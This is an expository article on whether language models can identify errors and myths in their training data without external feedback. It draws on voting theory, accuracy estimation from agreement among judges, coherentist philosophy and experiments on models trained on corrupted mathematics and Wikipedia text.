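# Can a model detect falsehoods in its training data without external feedback?

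## The question and what counts as outside help

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large collection called the training corpus. Corpora gathered from the web contain typos, outdated figures, careless labels and popular myths, far too many for people to check by hand. The question is whether the model can find these errors using only the corpus and its own predictions, without external feedback. External feedback is any information about what is true that comes from outside the corpus and the model, such as human labels, looked-up sources, the results of running programs, or measurements. Cost is one reason to want such a method. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give another in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which is that people cannot supply reliable labels for tasks beyond human ability.

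A method without external feedback has to rely on coherence, or how well a set of statements or labels fit together. One can measure coherence by logical consistency or by how well the model predicts each item from the rest. Coherence sometimes indicates truth, but relying on it can also preserve a mistake that runs through the whole corpus.

A training corpus might contain three errors. An article on the Thirty Years' War dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1684 because the writer swapped two digits of 1648. In a dataset of film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", an annotator has marked a furious review as positive. Several thousand pages repeat the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains.

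Hundreds of other pages give the date as 1648, so a model assigns 1684 a very low probability at that point in the sentence, and a search for improbable passages would find the error. Slips like this are common in real text. More than half of the Wikipedia contradictions collected in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date or a year. But the signal exists only because other pages repeat the fact. If the slip were in the birthday of a village clerk whom no other page mentions, the right date would be just as improbable as the wrong one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, one should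 expect a model fitted to that corpus to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Checking the mislabelled review takes one more step, because a model trained on it may have memorized its label. The solution is to train a model on the other reviews and use it to predict the label of this one, which is called a held-out prediction. If the annotators labelled most reviews correctly, the prediction is "negative" and disagrees with the recorded label. If they all marked sarcastic praise as positive, the model learns that mistake as part of the task, and its held-out prediction for a sarcastic review matches the wrong label.

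The brain myth produces no disagreement of this kind. Each page that repeats it makes the others easier to predict, and a well-trained model gives "ten percent" the highest probability as the continuation. A few pages by neuroscientists may contradict the myth, so a model could detect the conflict, but more pages repeat the myth than contradict it.

A scattered error is a falsehood whose form varies unpredictably from one occurrence to the next, such as a typo. A shared error either repeats in the same form across many documents or follows a rule, such as the myth or the annotators' habit with sarcasm. The distinction depends on the pattern in the corpus, not on how the mistake arose, so a typo that a thousand websites copy is a shared error.

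### What training on text rewards

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the tokens which actually come next receive more probability. In the notation of probability theory, training minimizes a loss

L(q) = E[−log q(x)],

where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, and E is the average over texts in the corpus.

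Suppose a sentence about how much of the brain people use occurs a hundred times in the training text, ninety times with the myth and ten times with the correction. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.9 and the correction 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 on that choice (with natural logarithms). A model that gives the myth 0.1 and the correction 0.9 has a loss of about 2.08. The loss is lowest when the probability of the myth equals its frequency in the text, 0.9, regardless of which version is true.

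*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely under the training text. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives the brain question as one of its examples from GPT-3, an early large model, and contrasts such answers with arithmetic mistakes, which are failures to predict the text well and become less frequent in larger models. Because imitative falsehoods match the training text, there is no reason to expect a better fit to that text to remove them.

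Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that truth is a useful feature for many prediction tasks, and a model may come to represent it internally even while it outputs something false. For instance, false text tends to be followed by more false text, so a model predicts better if it tracks whether the text it is processing is true or false. Much of the research on this subject tries to find this internal representation, a by-product of training.

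A base model has been trained only on the corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, along with human ratings, to turn base models into chat assistants. To get a model's judgment of a claim, one can put the claim in a prompt and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. One can also examine the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that uses those activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is true.

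Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semnani and colleagues' contradiction finder reached 0.751, so it ranks a contradicted fact above an uncontradicted one about three times in four. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't determine where to set the threshold for an alarm. A detector that ranks everything backwards scores near 0, but reversing its scores would bring it near 1.

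### Four abilities that need separate evidence

The claim that a model "detects" falsehoods can mean quite different things. The weakest version is that the model gives the true statement more probability than the false one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this on small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiment each problem occurred twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

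share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over every false version that the error generator can produce].

A model that only reproduces frequencies would put 50% of the probability on correct solutions. A model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) put 59.0% on them when the errors were random, and 48.8%, effectively no preference, when the errors followed one consistent false rule. Even 59.0% is a modest preference, since it leaves 41% of the probability on wrong solutions, and it doesn't identify any particular solution as wrong.

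Flagging false items requires a score for each item and a threshold. Low probability alone is a poor score, because rare surnames, clumsy translations and surprising truths are also improbable. A model can therefore favour true statements on average and still be useless as a filter if it mostly flags odd but accurate sentences.

Finding a contradiction does not by itself establish which side is wrong. In one case that Semnani and colleagues describe, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dated its creation to 1492. Their definition counts a fact as inconsistent if anything else in the corpus contradicts it, so both the true date and the false date qualify, and they leave the correction to people who consult the original sources. A careful reader might do better than chance from the corpus alone, because François was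 born in 1492 and the table's date looks like a value copied from the wrong column. There would be no such clue if the corpus contained only two bare dates a year apart.

Removing flagged examples may still not make a model more accurate. In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) ran two detectors of wrong labels on three Russian datasets, removed whatever each one flagged, and retrained. The test score (F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, averaged over the classes) rose in only one of the six cases. In that case, one method removed 829 of the 2,337 examples in the smallest dataset, and the score rose from 0.644 to 0.658. On a dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, the same method removed 1,567 examples and the score fell from 0.664 to 0.626.

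In five of the six cases, removing the flagged examples did less harm than removing the same number at random. On the smallest dataset, random removal lowered the score to 0.523. It seems that the detectors found examples that were less useful to the model than average, but that the harm from having fewer examples usually still outweighed the benefit of having cleaner ones.

### Degrees of outside help

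External feedback can enter an experiment unnoticed. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) examined techniques in which a model revises its own answers. Some earlier studies had used known correct answers to guide the revision, and without those answers the techniques made reasoning worse. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, sorted such studies by the source of the feedback. In work up to May 2024, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks, but correction worked well when reliable external feedback was available.

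A yes-or-no division into "supervised" and "unsupervised" hides most of this. The list below runs from the least outside help to the most.

1. Nothing but the corpus. The method uses the model's probabilities or held-out predictions and stops there. Labels that already sit in the corpus belong here, even though people wrote them, because nobody has vouched for them. Training on rewards that the model computes for itself comes close to this end. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on the model's confidence from rewards based on agreement among several sampled answers, neither of which requires a correct answer to compare with. Someone still has to choose the questions.

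2. A prompt that names the concept "true". Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a model label a dataset by searching for labels that fit together, and each example ends with the words "I think this Claim is", followed by True or False. Wording of this kind can matter a good deal. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages on false statements made from exam questions. When the prompt came from a student or professor who wanted reading on the false claim, the models objected in 65.3% of responses, and they generally objected more often when the prompt asked outright whether the statement was true. Naming a concept helps only if the model already represents it, however. Wen and colleagues also built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, told the model only to judge which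 poem was better, and got results no better than guessing.

3. A hand-written logical rule. For mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues add the rule that two different answers to one question cannot both be true. For comparisons, A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. Burns and colleagues use negation: the probabilities that "yes" and "no" are correct should sum to one. Such rules exclude trivial solutions, such as calling every claim true, which would otherwise make the labels look perfectly coherent.

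4. A few labels to set a threshold or a sign. The method of Burns and colleagues splits statements into two groups but leaves open which group is the true one. For their evaluation they took whichever assignment scored higher on the test set, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%. They also describe a way to do without labels, in principle. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is false as well, and the group into which it falls is the false one.

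5. Retrieval, tools and human review. Here the method looks up sources, runs code, or passes its flags to a person. Searching the corpus itself does not count as external feedback, however elaborate the search, but checking an article against the original document does.

Labels count as outside help here, but prompts and logical rules do not. A prompt or rule only specifies what kind of property to look for, while a label gives the truth value of a particular claim. Even one label is enough to determine the sign of that property, meaning which of its two opposite values corresponds to "true".

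Many methods called "unsupervised" use something from the middle of the list. Burns and colleagues present theirs as using no labels, which is true of the probe's training. The full procedure also relies on question prompts and the negation rule, and the reported accuracy depends on the test set's labels. Canavan and colleagues do the same with what they call completely unsupervised probes, choosing the sign that gives the higher AUROC. They also read the activations at the layer where one such probe had performed best on a set of mathematics problems with known answers. These choices are acceptable in a research paper, where the labels exist anyway. Someone filtering a corpus without labels cannot copy the steps that need them, and will probably get somewhat worse results than the published figures.

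Training after pretraining can also be a form of outside help. Kalai and colleagues note that base models may repeat factual errors from their corpus, and that later training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A chat assistant that rejects the brain myth may therefore be relying on corrections that people supplied after pretraining. Testing what the corpus alone can support requires a base model, so Canavan and colleagues define their problem for a pretrained model with no later training.

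## When agreement is evidence of truth

A method that relies on coherence treats agreement about a claim as a sign that the claim is true. The agreement may be between documents, annotators, different models, or repeated answers from one model. It is evidence of truth if these sources are right more often than wrong and their errors are less alike than their correct answers.

### Counting votes

The oldest result of this kind is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question independently, with the same probability of being right, above one half. Then the probability that the majority is right grows with the size of the group and approaches 1 (considering only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three and about 98%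 of the time in a group of 101. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

When a question has many possible answers, the most common answer can be right even if most voters are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes an extension by List and Goodin in which the most common answer wins. As the group grows, the winning answer becomes almost certain to be right if each member is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. For example, if only 30% of pages dated the Peace of Westphalia to 1648 and the rest were scattered over dozens of other years, none with more than 5%, then 1648 would still win easily.

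Independence is harder to achieve. Two people who have never met can make the same mistake because they read the same book. Documents that copy from each other can also share mistakes, as can language models trained on overlapping text. One can try applying the theorem only to questions where the shared evidence is the same, since the remaining differences between voters may then be independent. But on some of those questions the shared evidence is misleading, so most voters get them wrong.

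The encyclopedia entry gives a version of the theorem that allows for shared evidence. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence favors the truth, plus half the probability that it favors neither answer. If the evidence misleads people on 20% of questions and helps them on the rest, even an infinitely large group gets 20% wrong. Adding a million pages that draw on the same evidence to a corpus would not raise the limit above 80%.

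### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A simple majority vote gives every judge the same weight. Knowing which judges to trust would be better, and under the right conditions one can work this out without being given the correct answer to any question.

Take three judges who label claims as true or false, with accuracies p1, p2 and p3. Assume that their errors are independent, and symmetric in the sense that each judge is equally likely to err on a true claim and on a false one. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

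a12 = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2·a12 − 1 = (2·p1 − 1)(2·p2 − 1).

The quantity 2p − 1 measures a judge's edge over guessing. It is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who flips a coin, and −1 for one who is always wrong. The left side of the equation requires only a count of how often two judges agree. Three judges form three pairs, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves

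(2·p1 − 1)² = (2·a12 − 1)(2·a13 − 1) / (2·a23 − 1).

Suppose the accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The judges then agree at rates of 0.62 (first and second), 0.56 (first and third) and 0.54 (second and third). From these rates alone, we can compute the left sides as 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. For the first judge, 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, whose square root is 0.6, so p1 = 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 and 0.6 for the other two.

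A simple majority of the three judges is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the first judge alone. If true and false claims are equally common, and the first judge calls a claim true while the other two call it false, the first judge still has about a 53% chance of being right.

The estimates need a lot of data when the judges are weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. With 1,000 claims, chance could easily lower the lowest agreement rate from 0.54 to 0.524, which would raise the first judge's estimated accuracy from 80% to 89%.

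Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a more general problem that came up with patient records. Their model allows more than two categories and gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, so errors need not be symmetric. The documentation of Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a program that combines crowd workers' labels, describes two alternating steps. The first uses the current error rates to estimate the probability of each possible answer for each item. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each worker gives each response when a particular answer is correct. One can start from the majority answers and repeat the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

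Developers use the three-judge calculation to build training sets. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to groups of three "weak" sources, such as a keyword rule or an off-the-shelf classifier, and averages the estimates over the groups. On average, the software found the parameters 170 times faster than earlier methods, with labels of equal or better quality. The method requires information about which sources have related errors, so that it can avoid putting them in the same group. The user supplies this by default, although other methods can estimate it from the votes.

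### Swapping true and false

Taking the square root leaves two solutions. Accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 produce the same agreement rates as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In the second solution, the judges are mostly wrong, and every claim that was true in the first solution is false.

A single judge who is usually wrong is easy to spot. If the third judge were right only 40% of the time, the first would agree with that judge on 44% of claims, which is below chance. But the data cannot show whether the whole group is usually wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, deal with this by requiring every error rate to be below one half, an assumption about the world that cannot be derived from counts of agreements. They call this constraint very reasonable. It usually is for classifiers trained on labeled examples, but it is much less safe for popular misconceptions.

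### When the judges share a myth

Suppose all three judges now repeat shared myths on 20% of the claims and keep their old accuracies on the rest. They always agree on the myths and are always wrong about them. The agreement rate of the first two judges rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.696, and the other two rates rise to 0.648 and 0.632. The formula now estimates the first judge's accuracy at about 83%, but the real figure is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. It estimates the third judge's accuracy at 72%, but the real figure is 48%, slightly worse than a coin flip.

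The effect on individual claims is worse. All three judges agree on 48.8% of claims. The estimated accuracies imply that a unanimous verdict is 98% likely to be right, but it is right only 55% of the time. A filter built on these estimates would therefore assign its highest confidence to verdicts that are wrong nearly half the time.

The user could not tell from the answers that the accuracies were inflated. If true and false claims are equally common, both among the myths and elsewhere, three independent judges with the inflated accuracies would produce every pattern of agreement and disagreement exactly as often as the real judges do. Dawid and Skene's procedure would produce the same wrong estimates, because they fit the data perfectly.

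Medical researchers have met this problem in practice, since they often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no definitive one. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived formulas for three tests and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are dependent. They also had data on three hearing tests given to 666 people, along with a definitive diagnosis for comparison. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, sets the two side by side:

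| Hearing test | False alarms, estimated from agreement | False alarms, real | Misses, estimated from agreement | Misses, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

All six estimates are too low, and a theorem that Spencer takes from earlier work by Uebersax explains why. The procedure divides the cases into two groups in the way that best accounts for the agreement between tests, then measures each test against that division instead of the disease. Under fairly general conditions, this makes both kinds of error look rarer than they are.

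Spencer's other example resembles the myth more closely. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland about failing or near-failing grades, wording the question in three ways. Checked against the registrar's records, 26.2% of those who had received a D or an F denied it when asked directly. The estimate of this rate based on agreement between the three answers was 2.1%. Presumably people who hid or forgot a bad grade did so however the question was worded, and the method treated their consistent answers as accurate.

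### Allowing for dependent errors

A better method might estimate both how common the judges' errors are and how much they overlap. Platanios and colleagues showed why agreement rates cannot determine both. With N judges there are 2^N − 1 unknown error rates, one for each judge and one for each group of judges who might all err together. There are only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates, so there are always N fewer equations than unknowns. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) adds that the correlation between two judges' errors is a separate variable that their individual error rates do not determine.

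Platanios and colleagues developed a method that picks, among all the solutions that fit the agreement rates, the one in which the errors are closest to independent. They tested it on four classifiers that decided whether a noun phrase belongs to a category such as rivers or vegetables. One classifier used spelling, and the others used the adjectives, verbs and phrases that occur near the noun on web pages. Over 15 categories, the estimated error rates differed from the real ones by about half a percentage point on average, and the method ranked the four classifiers correctly in every category. An earlier attempt, which used three of the classifiers and assumed full independence, was off by 2.8 points and produced some impossible values.

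This is a good result, even though the errors were far from independent. On average, two classifiers erred together about nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Joint errors can still be rare at that ratio. If two classifiers each err on 3% of phrases, independent errors would coincide on 0.09% of them, and nine times that is still below 1%. The classifiers also used different kinds of evidence, so few phrases would have caused all four to err. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the average deviation was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

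The preference for independence does not protect against the myth that the three judges share. A fully independent solution fits their agreement rates exactly, so the method would choose it and again estimate the first judge's accuracy at 83%.

A fourth judge would make it possible to test whether the judges' errors are independent. If they all are, (2·a12 − 1)(2·a34 − 1) must equal (2·a13 − 1)(2·a24 − 1), and a shared myth usually breaks this equality when the judges differ in accuracy. Such checks are less dependable on real data. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, found this for the tests that medical statisticians use. Even a clear violation shows only that the judges have something in common, which could be a myth or a set of easy claims that everyone gets right.

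### Two worlds with the same corpus

This last ambiguity holds for any number of judges and any method. The judges could give exactly the same answers whether the 20% of claims on which they always agree are myths or well-known facts.

| Judge | Accuracy estimated from agreement | Real accuracy if the 20% are myths | Real accuracy if the 20% are known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 64% | 84% |
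| 2 | 80% | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 72% | 48% | 68% |

The estimates are nearly right in the second world and badly wrong in the first. More generally, a procedure without external feedback takes the corpus as input and returns a verdict on each claim, so if two worlds would produce the same corpus, it returns the same verdicts in both. Suppose a claim is true in one world and false in the other, and the procedure returns "true" with probability q. It is then right with probability q in the world where the claim is true and 1 − q in the world where it is false, and at least one of these probabilities is no higher than one half. A larger model or more computing time does not help, because the argument applies to any such procedure.

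One can assume that unanimous claims are generally true, because people agree about facts more often than about myths. This assumption is probably right for most corpora, but the corpus itself cannot confirm it. Looking up twenty of the unanimous claims in a reliable source would usually show whether it holds.

The argument applies only where the two worlds would produce the same text, and a popular myth may not meet that condition. If people used only ten percent of their brains, most strokes and head injuries would have no noticeable effect, and hospitals would have written very different case reports. A corpus that includes the real reports contains evidence against the myth, even if every sentence that mentions the ten percent figure endorses it. A model might find the conflict if it can connect the reports with the myth and has grounds for trusting the reports more. If only one page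 mentions a village clerk, the corpus has no such evidence against a wrong birthday on that page. The same is true of a convention that annotators applied consistently, if nothing else in the corpus depends on it.

### Coherence and truth in philosophy

Philosophers have argued about the same problem for much longer. According to coherentism, a belief is justified if it fits together with a person's other beliefs. Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two standard objections. The first is that fit among beliefs is internal and gives no guidance about the outside world. The second is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there may be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it. This second objection is close to the argument from two worlds.

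Coherentists can answer that a story becomes more probable when independent witnesses agree on it. In the classic version of this argument, C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that two independent liars would hardly ever tell the same false story, because there are so many to choose from. Suppose that one of 1,000 people committed a crime, and that each of two witnesses has a 10% chance of knowing who it was and otherwise names someone at random. A single witness is right about 10% of the time, but if both name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is about 93%.

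Laurence BonJour went further in 1985 and argued that the witnesses need no credibility of their own, as long as they are independent. This conflicts with probability theory, at least on the usual definition of independence. If both witnesses only guess, their agreement leaves the probability at its initial one in a thousand. Huemer and later Olsson proved the general point that agreement between independent reports can make a claim more probable only if the reports have some credibility individually.

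Some coherentists accept the mathematics but deny that it undermines their view. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, argues that coherentism rules out beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs, and that this is compatible with witnesses having some individual credibility. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, defends the value of agreeing reports using a different model of coherence, Paul Thagard's, which scores how well claims explain each other. But Thagard's theory also gives reports of observations some acceptability of their own. A corpus has no labels showing which sentences report observations, so anyone using the theory as a filter would have to decide which sentences get this added acceptability.

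Coherence is not a dependable measure of truth, even when witnesses are credible and independent. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann prove that no ranking by coherence can guarantee that more coherent information is more believable, other things being equal. They construct two sets of three claims and show that which set is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability.

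Olsson proved a related result about two witnesses who give the same report, which the crime example can illustrate. Agreement on one of 1,000 suspects is far more striking than agreement on one of two. If each witness has a 10% chance of knowing the culprit, it is also better evidence, because the suspect they name is guilty with a probability of 93%, compared with 60% when there are only two suspects. If each witness has only a 0.1% chance of knowing, agreement on one of 1,000 is worse evidence, with a probability of 0.4% compared with 50%.

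So a coherence score cannot by itself show which of two sets of claims is more likely to be true. That also depends on how reliable the sources are, and estimating their reliability from agreement depends on their errors being independent. Coherence can still serve as a rule of thumb despite the impossibility results. Olsson's survey cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all of the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one.

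## What training does by itself with a corpus that contradicts itself

Any detector built on a language model uses a model that has already learned from the errors it should find. If ordinary training favored the true side of each contradiction, it would already do much of the filtering. The training loss gives no reason to expect this, since it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. But real models never fit a corpus perfectly, and one argument is that their deviations from those frequencies favor the truth.

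### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. With a suitable code, a text to which the model gives probability q takes up about −log₂ q bits, so a lower loss means a shorter file. Anyone who wants to unpack the file also needs the model, which makes the total length

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits that it takes to describe the model M, and L(D | M) is the length of the data D when one encodes it with that model. A principle from statistics, called minimum description length, recommends the model with the smallest total.

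A corpus might contain 1,000 algebra problems, each appearing twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One set of rules produces all the correct solutions, so the model has to store it only once. If each wrong solution contains one of 16 equally likely slips, recording which slip occurred takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits per problem, or 4,000 bits in all. A model with limited capacity would learn the rules of algebra and leave most of the slips unlearned. But the wrong solutions might all come from one false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5. This rule is about as short as the correct one, so compression gives no reason to favor either.

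The argument predicts that training will filter out scattered errors but keep errors that follow a rule. It has a gap, because a model that cannot recall the individual slips may still learn that half of all solutions are wrong. It could then assign 50% probability to the correct solution and spread the other 50% over the 16 slips, which is the best possible prediction for a problem it has not seen. Experiments are needed to determine whether the correct solution gets more than half.

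### Measuring the preference

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on computer-generated problems. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong step-by-step solution. In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contains a random error, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type use the same false rule.

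The usual test measures how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This is misleading when a problem has many possible wrong solutions. Problems in the random version have 12 on average. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the rest evenly among 12 wrong ones, each wrong one gets about 4%. The correct solution is then more probable in every comparison, even though half of the probability is on wrong solutions. Adding more kinds of error to the generator could by itself improve the result further.

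Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the generator could produce for a problem and measured the correct solution's share of the total, as the first section described. With this measure, 50% means no preference, regardless of the number of possible errors.

| Parameters | Pairwise test, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule | Share, one false rule, equal lengths |
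|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's lead over random errors is 9 points above the no-preference line, but the pairwise test overstates this lead as 37 points. The correct solution has no lead over the false rule. The shares in the false-rule column are slightly below 50% because the false solutions are slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to have a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share at 86 million parameters is 49.3%.

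Small models also give probability to wrong solutions that never occur in the corpus, so their low shares do not mean that they favor random errors. On a related arithmetic corpus with no false solutions, where the ideal share is 100%, the smallest model reached only 64.1% and the largest 99.7%. On a second mathematics corpus, in which each problem occurs with either a correct or a wrong solution, the share was 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million.

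If the model gave every correct solution a probability of 59% and every wrong one 41%, its average loss on that choice would be 0.710, compared with 0.693 at exactly 50%. The difference is small, so training only weakly discourages such a tilt toward correct solutions.

Random errors do less damage than false rules to the answers a model writes. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve new problems by always choosing the most probable next token, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with false rules got 35.5%. Part of this gap may come from the same effect that distorts the pairwise test, since the correct answer can be the most probable one even when its probability is below half. The higher accuracy still benefits someone who only needs the model's top answer.

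### Is compression the cause?

Krestnikov ran two experiments to test whether compression explains the preference, and neither supported that explanation. The first used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random each time. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise result from 47% to 79%, which an earlier version of the paper treated as its main evidence. But the share barely changed, from 47.9% with one rule to 47.8% with two. With the second rule, the model only spread the same probability over two wrong solutions instead of one.

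The other experiment used a single false rule that adds a number from a table to a product. A larger table makes the rule longer to describe, so if the compression argument is right, the correct solution's share should rise with table size. At 86 million parameters, its share was 55.6% with 1 number in the table, 51.9% with 4, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64.

After these controls, Krestnikov withdrew three claims: that models disfavor a false system more when its description is longer, that they give rule-based errors more weight than they warrant, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Compression may still explain the main contrast, but no experiment has measured whether it does.

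The table with one number was an exception to the main result. Its rule adds the same amount to every product, so it is as coherent as any other, and it allows only one wrong solution per problem. Yet the correct solution had a share of 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. Training can evidently disfavor some consistent errors, though nobody yet knows which ones. This rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps valid, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why it loses probability when the other false rules do not.

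### Errors that the model can predict

In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how easily a model could predict the error, and tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems. In the learnable version, the wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten offsets, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which offset. In the random version, the generator picked a wrong answer at random. Krestnikov scored both versions against the same list of about 17 or 18 wrong answers per problem.

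| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54% to 57% |
| By one digit | 43% to 45% |
| By the sum of two or three digits | 48% to 49% |
| By the sum of all the numbers in the problem | 53% to 56% |

In the last row, a fixed rule also chose the errors, but no model learned it, and the result is about the same as for random errors. The comparison is imperfect, because this rule could choose from the whole list of wrong answers and the digit rules from only ten. Whether an error counts as shared may therefore depend on the model as well as on the corpus. A pattern too complicated for a small model to learn could act like random noise in its training, while a larger model might learn it as a rule.

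A share below 50% could mean that the models shifted toward the false system or that they became less sure of the arithmetic. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the rule selects, the correct one still had 65.1% at 474 million parameters. Its share against the whole list was 43.4%, so roughly 23% of the probability was on the rule's answer and a third was on other wrong answers. That fits the second explanation, but Krestnikov kept only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the models, so the saved data can't settle the question.

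### Beyond synthetic mathematics

To test ordinary text, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced the names in them. One version used a single mapping throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The altered paragraphs therefore all agreed that the Eiffel Tower stands in Tokyo. Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered text gave the original the higher probability in 46% to 49% of new pairs of original and altered paragraphs. The pairwise test suits this corpus because each paragraph has only one false version, although the altered paragraphs were somewhat longer and very few pairs had equal lengths.

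With random replacements, the original won about 70% of the time, but this is not evidence that the model prefers truth. A typical paragraph contains eight names, each with many possible replacements, so the original would win nearly every comparison even if the model had no such preference. The correct version's share of the total probability is not a useful measure either. For paragraphs with a single name, there were 2,764 false versions on average, and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct version only 5.6% of the total. The 59% figure for mathematics therefore has no counterpart for natural text.

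The previous section suggested that a corpus can contain evidence against a myth if other text depends on the facts. Krestnikov found preliminary support for this. When problems with a false rule included checks that relied on other areas of mathematics, the correct solution won 70.9% of pairwise comparisons in the smallest model, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% in the largest, up from 51.4%. Krestnikov did not measure the share in this case, so some of the gain may be an artifact of the pairwise test.

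One author did all of this work, and it mostly concerns formal mathematics. The largest models have about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies deploy, and were trained only twice per condition. Architecture may also matter. An older design with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2% at preferring correct solutions to random errors, while a newer design of about the same size scored 56.8%. The preference could easily be stronger or weaker in a commercial model. The failure to filter out a consistent false rule looks more likely to hold, because it recurred in nearly every setting.

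### When one version is more common

The experiments so far mostly used equal amounts of true and false data. When the false rule is coherent, even a modest majority of false solutions leads a model to favor them on most problems. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov's smallest model gave the false solution more probability on 72% of problems. When 80% did, the figure rose to 90%.

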